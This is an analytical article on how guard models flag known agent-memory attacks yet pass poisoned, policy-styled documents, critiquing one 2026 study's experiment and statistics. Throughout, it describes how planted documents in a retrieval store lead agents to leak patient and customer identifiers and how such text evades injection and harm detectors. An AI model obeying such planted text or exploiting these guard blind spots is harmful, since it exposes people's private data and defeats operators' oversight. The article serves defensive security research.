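# Classifier inversion: why guard models flag known attack corpora yet pass poisoned documents that read as policy

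## What do guard models do, and what are they asked to catch in a document?

Classifier inversion occurs when a classifier flags nearly all of one set of attacks on AI systems but almost none of another. The clearest reported case is in *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), which tested four classifiers on ten memory attacks in older styles and seventy poisoned documents that read like company policy. All four flagged all ten memory attacks, but two flagged none of the seventy documents.

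The classifiers in that experiment are guard models, programs that screen text going into or out of an AI system and label it safe or unsafe. Developers use them to protect agents, which are language models with access to tools. An agent can search a mailbox, query a database and draft a report, and it reads a good deal of text by other people along the way. A language model has no formal way of telling instructions from data, so a sentence in an email can redirect it much as a sentence from its user can. Liu (2026) notes in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that a guard model is the easiest remedy to install because it requires no change to the agent or its underlying model. Meta presents its toolkit of guards, *LlamaFirewall* (2025), as a last layer of defence for agents that act on web pages and emails.

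### The path of a document

A company could keep its internal rules in a searchable store and have agents write its reports. Ahad and colleagues built a small version of this system with three agents. One looks up governance rules, one summarises the obligations, and one writes the report for executives.

When someone uploads a document, an embedding model turns it into a long list of numbers (an embedding). Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A vector database, ChromaDB in this experiment, stores the text with its embedding. The database doesn't have to store the document's provenance (where it came from and who added it), and in the experiment it didn't. Ahad and colleagues describe storing no provenance as the default in three common agent frameworks.

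Later an agent needs a rule and sends the store a query. The embedding model $E$ converts the query $q$ as well, and the database compares it with each stored document $d$ by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing. The database returns the closest documents, three in this experiment, and the software pastes them into the agent's prompt. The agent uses them as background for its part of the work, and the last agent produces the report. This pipeline also writes the agents' outputs back into the database, so an error in one session's report can return as a source in the next.

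Similarity doesn't measure whether a document is true or whether anyone approved it. A planted document only has to be about the right subject to compete on equal terms with the 90 genuine documents for the three places.

A guard model can stand at several points on this path. Ahad and colleagues placed theirs at upload, retrieval and final output. Each guard gave up to five verdicts, or checkpoints, per document: one at upload, one for each of the three agents' queries, and one on the finished report. The guard has different information at each stage. At upload it has only the document, because no one has asked a question yet. At retrieval there is also a question, but the guard gets it only if the developer passes it along. At the end it has the report. The harm in this experiment was that reports contained customer or patient identifiers that data-protection rules keep out of them. A guard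 that has not been given the rule cannot distinguish a report containing a customer number from any other report.

Other designs put the check elsewhere. *$S^3$* (2026) presents a multi-stage defence for agents that draws on existing safety designs. One of those designs screens the user's prompt before the agent starts, and another screens retrieved memories before the agent plans. The detectors Liu tested screen everything a tool returns before it reaches the agent.

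### What each guard looks for

Guard models differ in the question their developers trained them to answer, and a comparison that pools them hides this.

Llama Guard 3, from Meta, is a harm classifier. It is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to sort text into a fixed list of categories, such as violent crime and hate speech; Ahad and colleagues count thirteen. Text that fits no category comes out as safe. (Meta has since released Llama Guard 4, which handles images as well.)

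An injection detector looks instead for attempts to take control of the model that reads the text. One example, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, classifies text as benign or malicious. It is tiny by current standards, with 86 million parameters in its larger version, and accepts at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, so a tester has to split a longer document and combine the scores. According to The Hacker News (2025), Meta designed it to catch direct attempts at manipulation and built a separate component, which inspects the agent's reasoning, to catch instructions that arrive through other people's documents. ProtectAI's detectors and PIGuard are also injection detectors. PIGuard also goes by its older name, *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024). Liu (2026), a different Liu, found that the models under the two names return identical scores on every input.

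These two kinds of guard perform very differently in practice. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) tested both on public benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 caught 68% of the harmful content and 37% of the manipulation attempts, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 2% and 77%, respectively. Neither result is a malfunction, because harmful content and manipulation can occur separately. A plain request for bomb-making instructions contains no manipulation, and an order to disregard everything above and say hello does no harm.

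AprielGuard, an eight-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow, gives a separate verdict on each of the two questions. Its developers trained it partly on simulated agent workflows, with tool calls and execution traces, and it accepts texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On their own test of such workflows, it caught 91% of attacks and flagged 1% of the harmless cases, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 75% of attacks and flagged 71% of the harmless cases. AprielGuard is therefore the guard one would most expect to catch an attack on an agent's memory, and Ahad and colleagues describe it as trained specifically for that. The support for "specifically" is limited, because the list of attack types behind the workflow test names only one attack under its memory poisoning heading.

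The other two guards in the experiment, IBM's Granite Guardian and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, check for categories of harm and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its own safety rules. Only Granite Guardian and AprielGuard passed all seventy documents.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection means inserting instructions into the text a model works from so that the model serves the attacker. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies it by how the instructions reach the model. In direct injection, the user types them to override the developer's rules. In indirect injection, a third party plants them in material the model retrieves, such as a web page or a calendar entry, and the user is usually the victim.

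Whether a sentence is an injection can depend on what the user asked for and who sent the text, and a guard that receives only the text has neither piece of information. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks its reader to send the completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has been successfully attacked if the user wanted a summary of the document, but has acted correctly if the user told it to carry out the document's instructions. Similarly, a request for details of a share offering may be routine from a colleague but an attack from an outsider.

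Memory poisoning adds a delay between planting an instruction and its taking effect. Many agents keep a long-term memory of past work and consult it before each new task. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes this cycle as two operations. After session $t$, the software updates the memory, $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$, where $\tau_t$ is the full record of the session, including any planted text that a tool returned. Before a session, it retrieves material relevant to the user's request $x_t$ from the memory left by previous sessions, $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$. An instruction that entered through one user's email can therefore resurface weeks later in a task where nobody opened that email. Ahad and colleagues use "memory poisoning" a little more broadly, to include a document that goes straight into the shared store through the ordinary upload form.

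The seventy policy-styled documents from Ahad and colleagues each read as a legitimate organisational rule and contain no open command to the model. The agent follows the rule because its developers want it to follow the organisation's rules. Ahad and colleagues still class this as indirect injection, which is fair given the route and the effect. But the documents lack the override command that injection detectors look for, and a rule about which fields belong in a report is not hate speech or violent crime either. Nor could a guard flag every document that tells its reader what to do, because in a store of company rules it would flag them all.

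### The attack sets

AgentPoison and MINJA are attacks on an agent's memory. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) plants a few records that pair ordinary requests with a wrong action, and uses optimisation to find a trigger phrase that makes the agent retrieve them. Without the phrase, the agent behaves normally. The attacker needs write access to the memory store. MINJA, introduced in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), does not require that access. The attacker only sends queries, as any user might, and induces the agent to write the bad records itself, such as records that swap one patient's data for another's. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of later test queries went wrong as intended.

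Both are methods for producing records, not fixed collections of texts, so a tester who wants "AgentPoison items" has to generate or write some. The test result depends on how faithfully the tester follows the method.

BIPIA, InjecAgent and AgentDojo are benchmarks of indirect injection. BIPIA, from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023), covers five tasks (questions about emails, web pages and tables, summarising, and code repair) and 250 attacker instructions, inserted at the start, middle or end of the material. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases; an "enhanced" version begins every attack with the same stock order to ignore earlier instructions. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack workspace,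 a travel agency and a bank, where an agent has to complete realistic tasks in several steps. Its first version combined 97 user tasks with attacker goals into 629 test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900.

These three benchmarks test whether an agent obeys the planted instruction. Testing a guard model with them also requires harmless texts of the same kind, because otherwise a guard that flags everything would get a perfect score. Liu obtained 339 harmless tool outputs by running AgentDojo's own correct tool calls with no attack in place.

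### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An injection detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of malicious texts that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, or at best leaves them unchanged. Here are invented counts for one detector, 100 malicious texts and 1,000 harmless ones:

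| Threshold | Malicious texts flagged | Detection rate | Harmless texts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90 of 100 | 90% | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.97 | 15 of 100 | 15% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all possible thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If we plot detection rate against false-positive rate for the three rows and join the points with straight lines from corner to corner, the AUROC is about 0.89. Despite this fairly high AUROC, an operator who tolerates one false alarm per hundred harmless texts has to use the bottom row, where the detector misses 85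 out of 100 attacks.

This bottom-row figure is called detection at a 1% false-positive rate. Liu argues that this is the figure that matters for deployment, because an agent reads far more harmless texts than malicious ones. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 texts, ten of them malicious. At a threshold of 0.50, the invented detector catches nine of the ten and raises about 2,000 false alarms. At 0.97, it catches one or two and raises about 100.

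Guards that answer in words are harder to compare. AprielGuard writes "safe" or "unsafe", so testing it yields one detection rate and one false-positive rate rather than a curve of one against the other. A tester who wants a score has to extract the probabilities behind the answer, as Liu did with two general-purpose language models used as judges.

False alarms also depend heavily on the kind of text. Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless sentences around words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore", and all four open-source detectors they tested flagged at least 40% of them. In Liu's measurements at the default threshold, the second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails and 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. Since one flagged output is enough to block a task, the detector would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks without any attack. A false-positive rate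 therefore describes a detector on a particular kind of text, and a threshold tuned on emails may produce a very different rate in a document store full of compliance rules.

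## What happened when the same classifiers read both kinds of attack?

Ahad and colleagues added the policy-styled documents, fifty about finance and twenty about health records, one at a time to their store of genuine documents. Each policy-styled document is designed to make the agents include a customer number, account number, patient number or medical record number in their reports. Rules such as Europe's GDPR and the American health-privacy law HIPAA forbid these identifiers in such reports.

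### The seventy documents

Most of the candidate texts came from a language model. Ahad and colleagues gathered nearly 3,000 records of real rules and filings, including American security standards, annual company reports and health-data standards. They then had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write policy documents based on them. Three annotators rated the results from 1 to 5 for plausibility and for concern. They believed that they were reviewing submissions to a compliance knowledge base and did not know that the study was about security. A document needed an average plausibility of at least 3.5 and an average concern of at most 2.5. (The appendix describes a concern score of 5 as "no concern whatsoever", which would make this rule keep the most alarming documents. It is probably a slip.)

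This left 87 machine-written documents. The researchers added 30 of their own, which were not rated, and drew the final 70 from the combined pool. Of these, 25 cite a regulation and name the forbidden identifier, and 35 cover subjects that all three agents ask about. The other ten never name the identifier, so a filter that searches for field names would miss them.

Ahad and colleagues designed the corpus to meet four requirements, one of which was that the documents pass the guards. However, the selection steps they describe use human ratings, not guard verdicts.

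They list the paper as under review and plan to release the corpus once a venue accepts it. Until then, other groups cannot run their own guards on the same seventy documents.

### What the guards flagged

The four guards were Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, AprielGuard and the five-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian 3.2. With five checkpoints each, they could give twenty verdicts per document, or 1,400 in all. Forty are missing because the database sometimes did not return the planted document, which leaves 340 verdicts per guard.

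The comparison set was much smaller, with five items in the style of MINJA and five in the style of AgentPoison. All four guards flagged all ten, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian returned "safe" at every checkpoint for all seventy policy-styled documents.

The other two guards did flag something. This table gives the share of policy-styled documents, or of the reports that followed from them, that each guard passed:

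| Guard model | Upload | First agent's query | Second agent's query | Third agent's query | Finished report | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 95.9% |
| WildGuard | 85.7% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| AprielGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged 14 of the 70 finished reports (20%) and nothing earlier. WildGuard flagged 21 reports (30%) and also stopped ten documents (14%) at upload, the only point where a flag could have kept them out of the store. A flag on a finished report may stop that report, but the document stays in the store, and the guard's output doesn't indicate that a document was the cause.

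Some of the paper's summary statements don't match this table, though the discrepancies don't affect the zeros for AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. The abstract says all four guards had zero detections, which is true of only those two. Ahad and colleagues also write that neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard flagged anything at retrieval. But WildGuard's 95.5% at the third query implies about three flags there, and its overall rate of 90.0% is correct only if those are included (10 + 3 + 21 = 34 flags in 340 verdicts). They also count 54 harmful documents that passed all four guards at every stage, but WildGuard flagged 21 reports, which leaves at most 49.

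At the last stage, AprielGuard flagged none of the reports full of patient numbers, though such reports aren't obviously outside its scope. *AprielGuard* lists privacy infringement among the model's safety categories and gives unauthorised data sharing as an example.

The results are also surprising given the same guards' scores on the simulated agent workflows that AprielGuard's developers built. Llama Guard 3 caught only 18% of the attacks in those workflows, yet it flagged all ten of the older-style memory attacks here. Granite Guardian caught 82% of the workflow attacks but also flagged 90% of the harmless cases, whereas here it flagged nothing in 340 verdicts. The workflows are much longer than a policy document and contain tool calls, so the two tests aren't directly comparable, but a guard can evidently be overcautious on one kind of text and not on another.

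### Whether the passed documents did harm

A guard that passes a harmless document has made no mistake, so Ahad and colleagues also had to show that the documents worked. They ran the agents with and without each document and compared the violation rates. The violation rate is the share of the three agents' outputs that contain the forbidden identifier. They call the difference the causal drift gap:

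$$\text{CDG}=\text{violation rate with the document}-\text{violation rate without it}$$

Suppose one of the three agents leaks a patient number when the store is clean, and all three leak it once the document is there. The gap is then $1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$. Subtracting the clean rate matters because some models put identifiers into reports even when the store is clean.

With gpt-oss-20b as the agents' model, five of the seventy documents had a gap of zero. The model leaked the identifier just as often without them, and Ahad and colleagues excluded them as invalid. Of the 65 that remained, 22 had a gap of 1, 26 had a gap of two thirds and 17 had a gap of one third. The mean is

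$$\frac{22\times 1+26\times\tfrac23+17\times\tfrac13}{65}\approx 0.692$$

or 0.643 if we put the five zeros back in.

The effect also appeared in four other models, all of them small by current standards:

| Model behind the agents | Mean gap over the 65 documents |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.692 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.614 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.519 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.508 |

The average across models is 0.595. Ahad and colleagues built their pipeline with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They also tried five documents in another framework, AutoGen, and four of the five increased violations there too.

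A search for the identifier's exact name found violations in 19.5% of outputs. When Phi-4, a Microsoft model, also judged the outputs by their meaning, the figure rose to 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the difference to outputs that convey the identifier without using its field name. The gap cannot exceed the violation rate with the document in place, so the mean gap of 0.692 evidently depends on the judge's readings rather than on exact matches.

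The harm also lasted. Ahad and colleagues ran 14 documents with a gap of at least one half with four of the models for twenty sessions, and tracked the share of outputs free of violations. By the fifth session this share had fallen to 19.3% of its starting value, and it was at the same level after the twentieth. In stores without a planted document, the share rose slightly. AprielGuard gave another 168 verdicts during these sessions, all of them "safe".

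gpt-oss-20b writes its reasoning in a separate field before it answers. For 59 of the 65 valid documents, this reasoning cited the planted document as the authority for including the identifier. In the other six cases, the model included the identifier without mentioning the document. None of the guards could use this evidence, because the last checkpoint receives only the finished report.

The "misattribution" in the paper's title comes from a further test. Ahad and colleagues took 64 cases where a planted document had done harm and applied three published methods for tracing an agent's failure to its cause. The first method attributed all 64 failures to the model. The second attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. An operator who trusted the first method would retrain the model and leave the planted document in the store.

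### Classifier inversion and two patterns that resemble it

Ahad and colleagues call the contrast between the ten flagged items and the seventy passed documents a "categorical inversion". The general pattern, classifier inversion, involves one classifier at one setting and two sets of attacks. If $s(x)$ is the score that the classifier gives text $x$, and $t$ is its threshold, then for attack sets $A$ and $B$

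$$P(s(x)>t\mid x\in A)\approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s(x)>t\mid x\in B)\approx 0.$$

AprielGuard and Granite Guardian meet this definition, with ten out of ten and zero out of seventy. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 come close if we count only verdicts on the documents themselves, but not if we include the finished reports.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) offers the nearest independent comparison to Ahad and colleagues' result, though it used different attacks and detectors. It separated memory attacks with detectable signs, such as an open command to remember something, from attacks that read as legitimate facts, policies or records of past work. PIGuard caught 51.7% of the first group and 18.3% of the second. PromptArmor, a defence that uses a much larger language model, caught 84.4% and 42.5%. Both detectors did worse on the attacks that looked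 legitimate, as Ahad and colleagues also found, but neither went from catching nearly everything to catching nearly nothing.

Rank reversal is about the order of several classifiers. Liu compared fifteen injection detectors on BIPIA and AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate. PIGuard came first on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of the injections, and thirteenth on AgentDojo, where it caught 2.1%. Overall, the two rankings were nearly unrelated rather than reversed. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones, was 0.01.

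The apparent inversion in PIGuard's two figures depends on the threshold, which Liu set separately for each benchmark to get the same false-positive rate. At the default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard flagged 92.6% of the injections in BIPIA and 73.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its AgentDojo rate falls sharply only when the operator raises the threshold to eliminate false alarms, which affect 20% of the harmless outputs at the default setting.

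Two classifiers can also swap ranks without either showing an inversion. In Liu's tests, Qualifire Sentinel caught 61.1% of the AgentDojo injections and Sentinel v2 caught 20.8%. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service work to which Liu added injections, Qualifire Sentinel caught 21.9% and Sentinel v2 caught 68.7%. An inversion can also occur without a change in rank. All four guards in Ahad and colleagues' tests scored ten out of ten on the older-style attacks, so there was no ranking to reverse.

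A classifier can also have an AUROC below one half on a single benchmark, which means that it tends to score harmless texts higher than malicious ones. The second version of ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.32 on BIPIA. At the default threshold, it flagged 9.0% of the injected texts and 12.6% of the clean ones. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC to 0.68.

Classifier inversion can occur without a guard scoring poisoned documents below genuine ones. If a guard gave policy-styled documents the same scores as genuine policies, all below the threshold, its AUROC on the two groups would be 0.5 and its detection rate zero. The AUROC could even be high if the planted documents tended to score above the genuine ones but still below the threshold. PIGuard had an AUROC of 0.83 on AgentDojo but caught 2.1% of the injections at the strict threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*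 (2026) reports that some other detectors also ranked texts reasonably well, but their detection rates fell sharply when the false-positive rate had to be low.

Lowering the threshold helps only if the planted documents score higher than genuine ones. An operator could then catch some of them, though false alarms may increase. Ahad and colleagues argue that the failure they found "is not a threshold issue", because the planted documents share no surface features with the attacks the guards learned from. They may well be right, but they report only the guards' verdicts, not the underlying scores, and the verdicts could be the same whether the planted documents scored higher than genuine ones or no differently.

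## How much does that experiment show?

Chance can't explain the contrast between the ten flagged memory attacks and the seventy passed documents. Suppose a guard flagged ten of the eighty texts at random. Only one of the possible choices picks out exactly the ten memory attacks, so the probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{\binom{80}{10}}=\frac{1}{1{,}646{,}492{,}110{,}120}\approx 6\times 10^{-13}$$

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 6 in 10 trillion for both AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. That rules out luck, but the two sets of texts differ in several ways, and the test doesn't show which difference matters or whether other texts would give the same result.

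### Ten out of ten and zero out of seventy

The textbook margin of error for a detection rate, $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is useless here because it equals zero whenever the observed rate $\hat p$ is 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval doesn't have this problem. For all-or-nothing results it takes a simple form, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence:

$$\text{lower bound for } n \text{ of } n=\frac{n}{n+z^2},\qquad \text{upper bound for } 0 \text{ of } n=\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

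The lower bound on the detection rate is $10/13.84\approx 72\%$ for the ten memory attacks, and the upper bound is $3.84/73.84\approx 5\%$ for the seventy documents. A guard that catches three in four of the older attacks on average would catch all ten about 6% of the time, and one that catches one in 25 policy-styled documents would miss all seventy about as often.

The gap between 72% and 5% is still wide, but ten items are too few to show that the guard catches nearly everything in one set, as classifier inversion requires. For MINJA-style or AgentPoison-style items alone, catching five out of five gives a lower bound of only 57%.

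### 508 verdicts are not 508 trials

Ahad and colleagues emphasise that AprielGuard returned "safe" 508 times. If these were 508 independent trials, the upper bound on its detection rate would be 0.8%. But 340 of those verdicts come from checking the same seventy documents, or the reports that followed from them, at up to five stages.

The other 168 come from the twenty-session runs, which added no new documents. The number matches fourteen documents times four agent models times three later measurements (after sessions 5, 10 and 20). Ahad and colleagues chose the fourteen from documents that AprielGuard had already passed at every stage, so further passes were to be expected.

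Statisticians correct for repeated measurements with an effective sample size. If each document gets $m$ verdicts and the correlation between verdicts on the same document is $\rho$, then $N$ verdicts are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With the 340 verdicts from the main experiment, $m$ is about 4.9. A correlation of 1 gives 70 effective trials, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 116. AprielGuard's own results can't tell us the correlation, because its verdicts never varied. WildGuard's results suggest that it is below 1, since WildGuard flagged ten documents at upload and none when the first agent retrieved them. In any case, only the upload verdict can keep a document out of the store, and there are just seventy of those.

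Even seventy may be too generous. One language model wrote most of the documents, and they fall into six groups: two subjects, each with three designs. The bound depends heavily on what we count as one observation:

| Unit of observation | Observations, none flagged | Upper bound on detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 508 | 0.8% |
| Document | 70 | 5.2% |
| Group of similar documents | 6 | 39% |

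The last row is deliberately extreme because it treats all documents in a group as copies of one another. If we also count the ten memory attacks as only two observations, one per style, Fisher's test gives a p-value of $1/\binom{8}{2}=1/28$, or about 0.04. Even then, the contrast is hard to attribute to chance, but we would know very little about the detection rate for a new kind of policy-styled document.

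### What were the ten flagged items?

The evidence from the ten memory attacks is the weaker half of the comparison. Ahad and colleagues describe the attacks only as "MINJA-style" and "AgentPoison-style". They don't explain how they made the attacks, at which stage the guards flagged them, or whether the attacks would have changed the agents' reports.

This matters because some versions of MINJA are much easier to spot than others. The attack starts with queries that openly state a false redirection, such as a claim that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's name. The attacker then shortens these queries step by step until they look like ordinary requests. A tester who copies an early version therefore gets a conspicuous item, even though the final version may not be conspicuous.

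Dong and colleagues tested detection of MINJA by asking GPT-4o to flag any query that might carry a risk:

| Agent under attack | Attack queries flagged | Harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records (MIMIC-III data) | 123 of 135 (91%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Medical records (eICU data) | 121 of 135 (90%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Online shopping | 53 of 135 (39%) | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering | 29 of 90 (32%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

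Five items would all be flagged about 60% of the time at the detection rates for the medical agents, but less than 1% of the time at the rate for the shopping agent. Dong and colleagues also tried a narrower prompt that described the redirection between patients. It caught 261 of 270 attack queries on the medical agents but none of the 225 on the other two agents.

*MEMSAD* (2026), which proposes an anomaly detector for agent memory, reports a very different result from a similar check. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, caught all 20 MINJA entries and all 20 AgentPoison entries, and flagged none of the 50 harmless entries in either test. The results probably differ because the two studies gave their models quite different material under the name MINJA. Neither study used the four guards from Ahad and colleagues' experiment, and Dong and colleagues screened queries rather than stored records.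 But together the studies suggest that a score of five out of five may depend as much on how the tester wrote the items as on what the guard can do.

### The plain-directive test

Ahad and colleagues argue that policy wording is what gets the documents past the guards. To test this, they rewrote five documents as plain directives. They removed the regulatory citations and the supporting reasons, and left a blunt order to include the identifier. They then ran the five directives through the guards at the upload stage:

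| Guard model | Plain directives flagged | Policy-styled documents flagged at upload | Fisher's $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 4 of 5 | 10 of 70 | 0.004 |
| AprielGuard | 1 of 5 | 0 of 70 | 0.07 |
| Granite Guardian | 1 of 5 | 0 of 70 | 0.07 |

They don't give a result for Llama Guard 3, although they ran all four guards.

For AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, the calculation is short. Each flagged one text out of 75, and the probability that a randomly chosen text is one of the five directives is $5/75\approx 0.07$. Ahad and colleagues compare the directives with the 65 valid documents instead, which gives $5/70$, also about 0.07. WildGuard flagged 14 texts in all, and the probability that at least four of the five directives are among them is

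$$\frac{\binom{14}{4}\binom{61}{1}+\binom{14}{5}}{\binom{75}{5}}=\frac{63{,}063}{17{,}259{,}390}\approx 0.004$$

So wording seems to matter for WildGuard. But AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, the two guards with the perfect inversion, passed four of the five directives even without the policy language, which weakens the claim that policy language explains their zeros. An order to put customer numbers in an export isn't harmful in itself, and many companies issue such orders every day. It becomes a violation only under a rule that the guard hasn't been given. The two guards may have passed the documents because they don't classify such requests as harmful, however they are worded.

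Five directives are too few to measure AprielGuard's catch rate precisely. The Wilson interval for one catch out of five runs from 4% to 62%, so AprielGuard might catch more than half of such directives in a larger test.

The comparison is also weaker than the $p$-values suggest. Each directive comes from a particular document, so the natural test compares each directive with its document and counts the pairs where the verdict changed. AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each changed their verdict on one pair, which is no evidence of a trend. Ahad and colleagues don't report which of the five original documents WildGuard flagged, but the most favourable case would be four changes, all in the expected direction, which chance alone would produce one time in sixteen. The directives were also much shorter than the documents, and the one example they print opens with a capitalised call for attention,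 so policy language wasn't the only thing that changed.

### Missing controls

The store held 90 genuine documents, but Ahad and colleagues don't report how the guard models classified them, so WildGuard's ten flags at upload are hard to interpret. If WildGuard would also have flagged 13 of the genuine documents, its detection and false-positive rates would both be about 14%, and a flag would not help tell planted documents from genuine ones.

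The same problem affects the finished reports. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard may have flagged some of them because of the forbidden identifiers, but they may also flag ordinary reports about patients or accounts. To measure harm, Ahad and colleagues also ran the agents without the planted documents, so they had suitable reports for comparison.

The ten memory attacks also need harmless memory records with the same layout as controls. This matters especially for Granite Guardian, which flagged 90% of the harmless agent workflows in AprielGuard's tests. If it reacts to the format of memory records, it would flag all ten attacks without recognising any of them as an attack.

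In another part of the study, Ahad and colleagues did test a defence on genuine documents. A-MemGuard, which was designed for agent memory, caught 7 of 14 planted documents but also blocked 8 of 10 genuine regulatory documents. Without the test on genuine documents, it would have looked like a partial success.

Ahad and colleagues also don't report the settings they used for the guards. *AprielGuard* describes two ways of submitting text. If the text is marked as a standalone item, the model checks all of it for harmful content and manipulation. If marked as a conversation, the model checks the assistant's last message for harm and the user's last message for manipulation. The model can also write out its reasoning before answering, which lowered its detection rate on simulated workflow attacks from 91% to 84%. Granite Guardian checks one category of risk at a time and needs a separate run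 for jailbreaks. A zero from either guard is more informative if we know which check the tester ran.

### How the documents were chosen

Ahad and colleagues selected documents that looked harmless to people. That is reasonable for a study of attacks, because an attacker would do the same, but it means the result of zero out of seventy applies to a set chosen to be hard to spot. It isn't an estimate for poisoned documents written as policy in general.

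The human check also covered only part of the set. Ahad and colleagues call the 30 unrated documents that they wrote themselves "design-verified", without explaining how they verified them. The counts in each group show that between 12 and 30 of the final seventy were unrated. For example, the researchers wrote all six financial documents that never name the identifier. Yet in the appendix they write that the annotators rated each of the seventy.

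It is also unclear whether the annotators found the documents harmless, because the concern scale as printed runs opposite to the selection rule. If the printed wording is wrong, they did find them harmless, as intended. If it is right, the rule kept the documents that worried them, which would undermine the claim that people can't tell the documents from real policy. It would also mean the guards passed documents that people found suspicious, a worse failure. Ahad and colleagues don't address the contradiction, but they plan to release each annotator's scores and instructions, which should resolve it.

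### Figures that don't agree

Besides the abstract's claim about all four guards and the count of 54 undetected documents, the paper makes other statements that conflict with its own contents:

| Statement | Conflicting passage in the same paper |
|---|---|
| There were 510 verdicts | The main text counts 508 |
| The database failed to return a planted document ten times | The appendix shows at least 13 failures among the 37 documents it lists |
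| Both guards with no detections were built for attacks on agents and their memory | Another table describes Granite Guardian as a detector of harm and jailbreaks |

The totals of 508 and 510 differ because the main text counts 168 verdicts from the twenty-session runs, while an appendix table counts 170. The project's web page gives 508 in its list of results and 510 in its summary. Ahad and colleagues don't explain the difference, but two extra "safe" verdicts wouldn't materially change the result.

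The paper comes closer to explaining the abstract's claim that none of the four guards flagged anything. Its main test of whether a document is valid requires only AprielGuard and Granite Guardian to pass the document, and it treats flags from the other two as partial detection at the output stage. This explains the focus on those two guards, but not why the abstract counts all four.

The figure of 54 has no such explanation. Ahad and colleagues say that the general-purpose guards flagged 11 of the 65 valid documents, which leaves 54. But WildGuard alone flagged 21 reports, and even if five of those belonged to invalid documents, the other 16 belonged to valid ones. The number of valid documents that passed every guard could be anywhere from 17 to 49, depending on how much the guards' flags overlap.

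This error affects the paper's wider argument about misattribution. Ahad and colleagues reason that an operator will blame the model because the logs contain a bad report and no alerts. In a system running all four guards, at least 21 of the 70 cases would have produced an alert. The alert wouldn't identify the planted document, but the operator would have more evidence than Ahad and colleagues assume.

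*AprielGuard* compares six guard families, including Granite Guardian, and lists only its own model as covering jailbreaks in agent workflows. Its developers stand to benefit from that comparison, but it agrees with Ahad and colleagues' description of Granite Guardian. So the experiment includes at most one guard built for this kind of attack.

### What survives

AprielGuard and Granite Guardian still passed all seventy documents in every version of the figures, and the comparison with clean stores indicates that 65 of those documents increased violations. This shows that a guard can pass a whole set of harmful documents, even if it was trained on attacks against agents. The claim that the same guards reliably catch older memory attacks rests on ten items of unknown origin, and the claim that policy wording explains the difference is well supported only for WildGuard.

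Independent tests by Dash and colleagues support the broader pattern. All four defences they tested caught a larger share of memory attacks with open signs than of those that looked legitimate. Besides PIGuard and PromptArmor, they tested CommandSans, which caught 68% of attacks with open signs and 28% of those that looked legitimate, and DataFilter, which caught 29% and 11%. They also ran the controls that Ahad and colleagues' experiment lacked. CommandSans flagged 45% of harmless texts and DataFilter 53%, so both flagged harmless texts more often than attacks that looked legitimate.

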